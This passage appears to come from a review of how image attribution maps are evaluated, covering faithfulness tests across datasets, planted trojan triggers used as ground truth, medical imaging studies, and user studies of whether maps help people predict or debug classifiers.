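Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. They scored the maps with 13 measures, most of them versions of the deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-n tests. As a control, they used maps that gave every pixel a random number. A method counted as better than random only if the difference was significant at the 1% level.

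| Datasets | Image size | Network | Comparison with random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | Two convolutional layers | Most methods do better on nearly every measure |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients do better on every measure |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 | Different methods do well on different measures |
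| ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet18 | Different methods do well on different measures |

On the CIFAR datasets and the large photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some measures, and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and expected gradients on others. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that this is because the first two methods produce coarse maps and the other three produce fine ones, but that can't be the whole explanation. They expected IROF, which removes whole regions, to favour methods that find the right region even if they miss the most important pixels. Yet in their detailed comparison on ImageNet, DeepSHAP clearly beat Grad-CAM on IROF, although Grad-CAM won on most of the other measures.

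The comparison of DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT is a clearer example, because which method does better depends on the dataset. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several reference images, so it takes more computation but has a stronger theoretical basis. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of the images by most measures. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10. On MNIST digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every measure.

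Image size, network and task all differ between MNIST and ImageNet, so these comparisons don't show what causes the change. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same image size and network design, but their results differ, so something about the pictures or the task must also matter. One way to separate the causes would be to train a ResNet18 on MNIST digits enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. If the results still looked like those for ordinary MNIST, neither the number of pixels nor the network design could explain the difference.

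Most measures also ranked the methods more consistently from image to image on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on the other datasets, perhaps because images of a single digit on a black background are so similar. But consistency didn't clearly differ between the 32-pixel and 224-pixel images, so larger images don't simply make rankings less consistent.

The tests also behave differently on larger images. IROF divides an image into about 100 regions. In a 28-by-28 digit, each region contains about 8 pixels, so removing regions is fairly similar to removing single pixels, and the scores from IROF and the ordinary deletion test agree fairly closely. In a 224-by-224 photograph, each region contains about 500 pixels, and the scores agree less. Sensitivity-n becomes noisier on large images because it samples only 100 random sets of pixels from a far larger number of possible sets. Gevaert and colleagues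 repeated the measurement 100 times on the same images and found that removing random sets of regions instead of single pixels gave a much steadier score for photographs.

They advise running a small trial on the images that the maps will have to explain. In their ImageNet example, they ran every measure on 64 images and dropped the measures that ranked the attribution methods too inconsistently from image to image. Where several measures gave nearly the same information, they kept one. They then compared the methods on the remaining measures. This avoids relying on a ranking from another dataset, though a consistent measure can still be biased.

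### How similar are the rankings for MNIST and ImageNet?

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, published scores for the same methods on both datasets, which makes it possible to compare the rankings directly. Their tests don't use a fill value. They look for the smallest change to the pixel values that makes the network choose a different class, and they restrict which pixels may change:

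- In the first test, the pixels with the highest attributions stay fixed and only the others may change. If the map has found the important pixels, changing the answer should take a large change elsewhere, so a high score is good.
- In the second test, only the pixels with the highest attributions may change. A small change should then be enough, so a low score is good.

The researchers varied the number of top-ranked pixels and used the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 100 images, as the score. Finding the smallest change is too hard for a network of realistic size, so they used a standard gradient search, which finds a change that works but may miss a smaller one.

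One advantage of these tests is that they can credit a map for marking empty space. In one MNIST example, the network might have read a 7 as a 4 or a 0 if certain black pixels had been white. Changing those pixels is an easy way to change the answer, so a good map should mark them. A deletion test that fills pixels with black would leave them unchanged, so it would give no credit for marking them.

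The table shows the scores and ranks for the first test. LOO hides one feature at a time, and BBMP is Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 search for a mask. CFX marks the pixels that differ between the image and a similar one that the network puts in another class. Greedy-AS is Hsieh and colleagues' own method, which builds a set of important pixels step by step to improve the test score.

| Method | MNIST score | MNIST rank | ImageNet score | ImageNet rank | Difference in rank, squared |
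|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 1 | 31.62 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 2 | 26.88 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 88.00 | 3 | 27.13 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 4 | 26.01 | 5 | 1 |
| BBMP | 78.58 | 5 | 21.56 | 7 | 4 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 6 | 18.25 | 8 | 4 |
| LOO | 74.14 | 7 | 22.29 | 6 | 1 |
| CFX | 69.88 | 8 | 27.12 | 3 | 25 |

The scores themselves aren't comparable between datasets, but the ranks are. Spearman's rank correlation is

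ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. The squared differences add up to 40, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 40) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.52.

With eight methods, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about one time in ten.

CFX accounts for most of the disagreement, since it moves from last place on MNIST to third on ImageNet. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.86. But Greedy-AS was bound to do well on both datasets because it is designed to optimise this kind of score. If we leave out Greedy-AS and keep CFX, the correlation falls to 0.29.

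Near ties make the result even less certain. On ImageNet, less than 0.3 points separate second place from fourth. If CFX and expected gradients swapped places there, the correlation for all eight methods would rise from 0.52 to 0.67. The comparison is too small to reliably estimate how well rankings carry over to harder images, but it shows that an individual method's place can change greatly.

The second test gives a correlation of 0.71, but the comparison with random maps is more informative. On MNIST's digits, the random map came last with a score of 193.75 (lower is better), far behind SHAP at 101.49 and LOO at 104.38. On ImageNet's photographs, the random map scored 56.11 and beat SHAP, LOO and BBMP.

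Hsieh and colleagues also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests with random fill. The correlation between the MNIST and ImageNet rankings, calculated from their scores, is 0.57 for deletion and 0.52 for insertion. SHAP moved from sixth place on MNIST to first on ImageNet in the deletion test, but it did worse than the random map in the ImageNet insertion test. Because SHAP's ImageNet maps looked noisy, Hsieh and colleagues suspect that its good deletion score came from pixels whose removal disturbs the network without removing anything meaningful. The poor insertion score fits that explanation. A change in rank between datasets therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method has become more or less faithful.

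### Planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier

Planting evidence in photographs avoids some of this uncertainty, because the experimenter knows what caused the answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet50 to give specific wrong answers when any of 12 triggers, of three types, appeared. Security researchers call such a planted fault a trojan.

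| Type | How the trigger appears | Example | How often it worked on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted anywhere in the photograph | Smiley emoji → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph takes on a texture | Elephant skin → "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the scene | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues planted each patch or style trigger by altering one in every 3,000 training images and changing its label. They blurred the patches' edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

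They then tested 16 attribution methods on images with patch triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. For each map, they measured the correlation between the attributions and the area covered by the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector. This is a poor result, because the patch covers only 8% of the image, whereas an edge detector responds to edges everywhere in it. They placed the patches at random, so a bias towards the centre gave no advantage.

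Some low scores may still be unfair. Two of the four patch triggers work only when the image also contains a particular object. A green star changes "wallet" to "orangutan", but the network learned to ignore the star on other objects. A faithful map for "orangutan" could mark the wallet as well as the star, which would lower its correlation with the patch. A map could also score lower for marking only the part of a patch that the network used, such as the eyes and mouth of the smiley. Neither objection explains why an edge detector, which has no information about the network, does about as well as most of the methods.

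*EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, an online essay by a member of the same team, cites such comparisons as a reason to doubt that attribution maps can show people much that is new. Casper and colleagues add that even a perfect attribution map only explains an image that someone already has. If no one has a photograph with the smiley patch, no map will reveal the fault. They therefore favour methods that create images from scratch, including hidden-unit visualisation. These methods don't need an example of the trigger and did better on the task overall, though Casper and colleagues still see much room for improvement.

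### What simple data can settle

Critics of toy problems argue that a network for reading MNIST digits is rarely worth explaining, because a simpler model that people could inspect directly could often do the same job. They also worry that researchers will favour methods that work only on mechanisms simple enough to understand at a glance. They see success on a small network as valuable mainly if the method can realistically be extended to a large one. The results for SHAP and LOO support this concern, since neither kept its advantage over random maps in the second of Hsieh and colleagues' tests.

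Simple data is still useful because an experimenter who draws the images knows what information they contain. Small networks also train quickly, so the experimenter can repeat an experiment with new random weights or another fill value.

Simple data can also refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values of MNIST digits. Their algebra applies to any network whose first layer adds a constant to a weighted sum, so no one needs to repeat the experiment on photographs.

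A success on simple data is weaker evidence. It shows that a method can work, but the method may depend on something the simple images share, such as a black background.

A low score on simple data doesn't always refute a method either, because the simplicity of the data can cause the failure. For example, a deletion test may fill the black gap in a digit with black, which changes nothing. CFX did worst on MNIST in the first of Hsieh and colleagues' tests but was close to second place on ImageNet. Before rejecting a method, a researcher should find out why it failed. The result is much more useful if the cause also exists in larger networks.

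Taimeskhanov and colleagues' work on Grad-CAM and disconnected regions shows how to connect findings on simple datasets to harder images. They used a theorem and an MNIST example to show how the fault arises, but they needed an experiment with VGG16 on ImageNet to find out how serious it was in a trained network.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Medical scans and everyday photographs are difficult in different ways. Chest X-rays look much alike, and the part that matters may be small, faint or spread over several places. A doctor may also need to know exactly where the evidence is, while a rough idea is usually enough for someone looking at an attribution map for the label "dog".

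Researchers have tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in the test images, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a tube or pacemaker. Because experts draw different outlines, three other radiologists marked the same images independently to show how closely experts agree. Their outlines overlapped most with those of the first two for an enlarged heart, where the average overlap was 0.72.

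Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but it was less accurate than the second group of radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap score was 24% lower than theirs, and its pointing-game score was 29% lower. However, its overlap score was significantly higher than theirs for two findings, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

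Simple datasets largely lack the features that made X-ray findings hard for Grad-CAM. It did worse when the finding was small, long and thin, or irregular in shape. When a patient had the same finding in several places, the map often merged those places into one large area. The researchers suggest that low resolution is part of the reason, because Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells and the original X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell then covers a square more than 140 pixels wide, which is far too coarse to trace a thin tube. This limitation would be less obvious on MNIST or a typical ImageNet photograph, where one compact object fills much of the picture.

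The network was very good at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it would score the one with the device higher about 97% of the time. But the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay on a device in only 36% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the points radiologists chose.

This could mean that Grad-CAM mislocated the evidence the network used, or that the network detected the devices from something else in the picture, in which case the map would be a useful warning about the network. As with low scores on mosaics, comparing maps with outlines can't show which explanation is right. Either way, the result shows that a doctor shouldn't use the map to find the device.

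### Breast MRI and the choice of test

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tests whether the maps reflect what the network used, without relying on outlines. Its classifier is a transformer that labels a breast MRI scan as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The public dataset contains 1,022 scans of single breasts, including 116 for testing. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

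The study's deletion tests removed patches of the scan in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a single brightness value: a "black" far below any value in the test scans, a "white" far above any of them, or the lowest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the transformer's attention to the patch, so the patch plays no part in the computation and needs no fill value. Ordinary convolutional networks have no direct equivalent of attention masking.

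The table shows average deletion scores for a random order and four of the attribution methods. Lower scores are better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients for the chosen class.

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
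| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

All the methods scored about the same as random removal with black fill, but better than random with attention masking. A researcher who used only black fill could have concluded that none of the maps contained useful information.

The scores with black fill may be hard to separate because a few black patches disturb the network so badly that it gives the same three probabilities for every scan. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the average confidence over the three classes would be one third, whatever the scans show and whatever order the patches are removed in. The scores are all close to that value. The study likewise attributes the lack of separation to images that are too unlike real scans.

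The study's figures don't fully support its conclusion that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on the fill. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM took the first two places with every fill. They sometimes swapped places, but their 95% confidence intervals always overlapped. HiResCAM was always last of the four methods in the table. The fill mainly affected how far apart the methods were and whether they did better than random removal at all. Switching from deletion to insertion changed the order more clearly, since HiResCAM then moved ahead of Grad-SAM.

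Grad-CAM did better than attention rollout only when its maps were specific to a class. Some attention-based methods give one map per scan, whatever the class, so the study made comparable versions of the other methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. With attention masking, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, and its confidence interval then overlapped with that of random removal. Attention rollout, which never uses the class, scored 0.413.

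In the study's example of a malignant tumour, all the methods with class-specific maps highlighted the lesion. A doctor would have had little reason to prefer one method to another from that example, although their deletion scores across the test set differed considerably. These results come from one task and one network, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate classifier. But black fill could cause problems for any scan classifier, because a value that is ordinary on MNIST can be far outside the range of a normalised scan.

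### Why tests often stay small

Evidence from larger images is scarce partly because the tests require so much computation. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with stability tests in *Rethinking Robustness*.

They argue that such a test is fair only if the network treats the original image and the slightly altered one as similar. If the network's classification changes, a faithful map may have to change too, so the network could be the cause of an unstable map. In one example, they added random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value. The new images looked like the original, but the network misclassified about half of them, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

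Kiourti and colleagues therefore use only altered images that keep the same class and nearly the same logit. Their score is

OSR(x) = average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖,

where g(x) is the map for the original image and x̃ is one of the altered images. A low score means that the map is stable. To make the altered images, they train a separate generator for every image they want to test. This takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about 3 minutes for a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels. For 256 images, the number that Gevaert and colleagues took from each dataset, that would be a little over 3 hours for CIFAR-10 and almost 13 hours for X-rays.

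On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the X-rays, OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for an accurate network and a poorly trained one, while an older stability measure did not. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR tests the attribution method separately from the quality of the network. But a stable map need not be faithful. A method that highlighted the same blob in the middle of every image would get a perfect OSR score of zero. In their results, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but did worst on a test of faithfulness.

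They wanted to compare OSR with the second of Hsieh and colleagues' tests, which changes only the top-ranked pixels. They could do this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on the X-rays. Calculating the score, or making maps with Greedy-AS, didn't finish within hours unless they reduced the number of samples. Hsieh and colleagues had published results for only 100 ImageNet photographs. More computation or different settings can therefore make the test possible, but another team may not be able to repeat it.

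A long running time can also lead researchers to change a test rather than abandon it. Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness with a test like Sensitivity-n. They removed random sets of 392 pixels from MNIST images and 512 from CIFAR-10 images, which is half the image in each case. For the X-rays, they removed 1,500 pixels, only about 3% of the image, to keep the running time reasonable. A lower score on the X-rays could come from removing a smaller share of the pixels, so it wouldn't show that a method was less faithful on scans than on digits.

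## Do attribution maps help the people who use them?

People make attribution maps to learn about a classifier, but most of the tests described so far only compare a map with the network or with an outline. A map could pass every automatic test without teaching its reader anything. User studies test directly whether people learn from maps. They show that maps help with some tasks and not others, and that automatic scores poorly predict which maps will help.

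### What a user test can measure

User studies of attribution maps mostly measure one of four things:

- whether people can predict the network's answer for a new image, which researchers call forward simulation
- whether they can tell when the network's answer is wrong
- whether they can find a fault in the network, such as reliance on a hospital's tag in an X-ray
- whether they trust the network or like the maps

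For the first three, the experimenter knows the correct response and can count how often people give it. More trust, however, is an improvement only if the network is accurate enough to justify it. If a map makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong, they will accept more mistakes, even though a questionnaire about trust would show an improvement.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that in 86.7% of their evaluations, experts trusted the network more after seeing Grad-CAM maps. The paper warns that agreement with experts doesn't prove that the maps are faithful. The trust ratings also don't show that the experts classified more cells correctly.

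*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a stricter design, with time-series plots instead of photographs. Participants see 20 plots with heat maps, predict a simulated AI's answer for each and learn whether they were right. They then predict 20 more answers without feedback. The experimenters vary only one thing between groups, which is how much the heat map overlaps with the part of the plot that determines the answer, from 100% down to 55%. Any difference between the groups must therefore come from the map's correctness, not its style.

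### Learning to predict the network

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps help people learn a classifier's rule. They used three tasks with two classes each:

- Huskies and wolves: the network had learned from biased photographs and relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Leaves: the classes were two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
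- Foxes: the classes were kit fox and red fox, which an ImageNet classifier often confused.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the network's answers and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps matters because participants could otherwise score perfectly using maps that merely encoded the answer. In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong on half the images, so a participant who always named the correct animal would be right half the time.

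Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 240 per task after screening, or roughly 30 per group. One group saw no maps. A control group saw maps from a program that marks whatever stands out visually, without using the classifier. This control tests whether any coloured overlay would help, perhaps by making people look more carefully.

They defined the usefulness of a method as

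utility = (accuracy of people who trained with its maps) / (accuracy of people who trained without maps).

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three sessions, with the utility in brackets.

| Maps seen in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Gradient | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
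| Gradient times input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps. On leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better. On foxes, the groups didn't differ significantly. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method, and it is the only one with a significant benefit in two tasks. But Grad-CAM's benefit on huskies and wolves was the largest in the study.

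They explain the difference between the first two tasks by the size of the features the networks used. A snowy background is large, and a coarse Grad-CAM or occlusion map marks it as one area. The gradient breaks it into scattered dots, which a reader could mistake for many small features. On leaves, the network seemed to rely on veins or the leaf's edge, which the gradient can mark precisely but a coarse map covers with a blob.

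The results for the fox images need another explanation. Colin and colleagues point out that a map shows which parts of an image the network relied on, but not what it detected there. To test whether this mattered, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. Utility was lower when the regions looked more alike, and the regions in the fox images had high similarity for every method.

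This fits the results, but three tasks are too few to establish it. The tasks also use different networks and differ in how simple the rule is. "Snow means wolf" is easy to learn from 15 examples, but a network that confuses two foxes may not be following a simple rule.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People using a classifier often need to know whether to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay participants a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, extremal perturbations or a salient-object detector, which marks the most noticeable object without using the classifier. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly to the new one.

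| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest examples than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object detector, and the three kinds of heat map didn't differ significantly from one another. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbations or the nearest examples than with the confidence score alone.

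These accuracies come from an unusual mixture of images. The network had classified a third of them correctly and misclassified another third, and the rest were adversarial examples, which it also got wrong. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any group did on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on ordinary photographs by weighting their results according to how often each kind of image occurs. On ImageNet, a rule that accepts every answer above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heat maps reached as much as 88.8%. The salient-object detector helped about as much as the real attribution maps did, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

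For ordinary photographs of dogs, the confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time. People with heat maps did worse, and people with nearest examples did slightly better, at 82.9%. Examples give people something to compare with the photograph. If the network labels a bird a lorikeet, three pictures of lorikeets may show a pattern that the bird lacks, whereas a heat map usually marks the bird whether the label is right or wrong.

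Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM maps. They call the difference substantial, but the groups were very small. Even if every answer were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

### Do better automatic scores mean more help?

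In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared user performance, trust and automatic scores in one experiment. Their participants were graduates in information or communication technology. The final sample is 168 in the text but 166 in the tables. Each person saw maps from only one method: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME.

There were 12 rounds, each about one ImageNet class. Participants saw three photographs with their attribution maps and estimated how often a ResNet50 classifies that class correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs the classifier would get right.

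| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of attribution inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

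Grad-CAM helped people most, but the differences were small. Compared with Grad-CAM, people's estimates of accuracy were worse by 2.2 percentage points with guided backpropagation (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.2) and by 3.2 points with LIME (1.3 to 5.1). For single images, only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so people did only somewhat better than chance with any of the maps. Satisfaction averaged about 3.9 to 4.0 out of 5 in all three groups, and neither satisfaction nor trust differed significantly between them.

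The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether even Grad-CAM helped. Grad-CAM also had an advantage in presentation, since its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph. The photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind those from guided backpropagation, although all participants could see the original directly above the map.

Guided backpropagation had the best value on four of seven automatic measures, even though its maps barely depend on the class. It had the best deletion score but the worst insertion score. The two measures of simplicity also ranked the three methods in opposite orders, possibly because Kares and colleagues misread the "sparseness" measure, treating a low value as a sign of a simple map. If so, guided backpropagation had the best value on five measures, and some of the associations they call counterintuitive would have the expected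 direction.

They also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. The deletion score and the share of attribution inside the object's box each had this association for two of the three methods. An entropy-based measure, one of two measures of simplicity, had it for guided backpropagation but had the opposite association for Grad-CAM. The remaining four measures had either no association or the opposite one, depending on the method. All participants judged the same 12 classes, and the analysis didn't account for differences between classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced some of these results.

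Colin and colleagues found no sign that maps with better deletion scores are more useful. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the best by deletion score. Faithfulness may still be useful to people, since the deletion test may be a poor measure of it. Changing the fill used for deleted pixels can reverse the ranking of methods.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how human accuracy correlated with scores on the pointing game and two measures of overlap with the object's bounding box. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and most were close to zero. But they included only images that the network had classified correctly. Accuracy on those images is how often people accepted a correct label, so the comparison can't show whether better-placed maps help people catch the network's mistakes.

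### Finding wrong labels and false cues

Engineers also use attribution maps to look for faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) created several faults on purpose. To create one, they trained a network on images of birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network could then predict the class correctly from the background alone 97% of the time, and the attribution maps marked the background.

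In another test, they swapped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared each mislabelled image's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label, and the structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. The maps were therefore of little use for finding the wrong labels. This may not be the method's fault, because a network that learned to call a particular dog a bird may still have relied on the dog's pixels.

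In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs with the network's predicted labels and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the network for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. People noticed that the maps for the network that relied on the background marked unexpected places, but many weren't sure enough to reject it. They firmly rejected networks trained on mislabelled data or with reset weights, mainly because the predicted labels were wrong.

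In that experiment, the false cue filled the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of images. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

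The table shows how closely the maps for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method should score high for the faulty network and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog breeds, faulty network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
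| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog breeds, the scores for the two networks are nearly the same, and the gradient marked the tag slightly better for the network that didn't rely on it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have little reason to conclude that the network was faulty. The scores measure structural similarity, which can be high because both maps are dark almost everywhere, so they probably overstate how clearly the normal network's maps marked the tag. The methods did even worse on the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight.

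Two hundred people then rated networks for dog breeds on the same scale from 1 to 5. Half the conditions included a warning about possible false cues. With or without the warning, the median rating for a faulty network was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad was ineffective because people didn't reject the faulty network. Still, people who saw the maps were less willing to recommend it than people who didn't, so the maps seem to have raised some doubt. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies, led people to reject the network. It worked only with a warning, as expected, because the user has to name the suspected cue.

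### Why a faithful map can be useless

Suppose a network looks only at the ears and answers "kit fox" if they are large and "red fox" if they are small. A perfectly faithful map marks the ears in every photograph. Someone who sees only the map can only guess which answer the network gave, because the map is the same for both. Someone who also sees many photographs with the network's answers might work out the rule by comparing the ears, but the map helps only by narrowing down where to compare. That helps a lot if the network relies on something the reader would have overlooked, such as snow in the background, but hardly at all if the reader was already looking at the animal's face.

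A map also can't show a cue that isn't in the image, as Casper and colleagues pointed out about planted triggers. To learn from a map that a network relies on a hospital tag, the user has to choose an X-ray that contains the tag and notice that the tag matters.

Finding an error takes even more knowledge. A map may correctly show that the network used a dog's muzzle to name its breed, but the reader can't judge the answer without knowing what that breed's muzzle looks like. This may be why lay users did so badly on dogs.

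### Studies with doctors

Doctors do have this kind of knowledge, but in recent, carefully designed studies, attribution maps gave them small gains at best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that clinicians generally rated the maps favourably in questionnaires, but the more rigorous experiments were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, so the maps added only 0.8 percentage points. When doctors changed a decision because of the explanations, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

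*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer benefit. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations as well. The effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.29), and although 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse. The explanations imitated a dermatologist's reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a plain heat map would have helped.

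The highest accuracy in these studies comes from a weaker design. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which could explain both improvements.

Maps can also fail to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted half of the false AI diagnoses of X-rays across all types of explanation, and heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. The best type, a box around the finding with a written report, still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per type, so the ranking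 is uncertain.

Other doctors have disliked the maps. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained that the highlighted areas were too broad and sometimes in the wrong place. Five of them fully distrusted the network and the other two leaned towards distrust. We can't infer from low trust, or from high trust, whether the maps would have changed the radiologists' accuracy.

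*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether the maps contain information doctors could use to spot errors, using three attribution methods and two kinds of network at three sites. A map that overlapped well with the marked finding was not good evidence of a correct diagnosis, and the relationship between overlap and correctness reversed depending on the site. The study had no human readers, but a doctor who took a well-placed map as a sign that the AI was right would have been relying on poor evidence.

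### Short training, lay participants and easy tasks

People in these experiments may have had too little time to learn. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues trained on 15 images, and the whole experiment took 5 to 8 minutes. Some results support this objection. On huskies and wolves, accuracy rose from 53.9% in the first session to 73.3% in the third with gradient maps, and from 55.7% to 62.9% without maps. Even on foxes, the groups with SmoothGrad and gradient times input improved from about 50% to over 61%, and finished slightly ahead of the group without maps. With 30 people answering seven questions per session, these gains may be partly due to chance, but a longer experiment might still have found a benefit.

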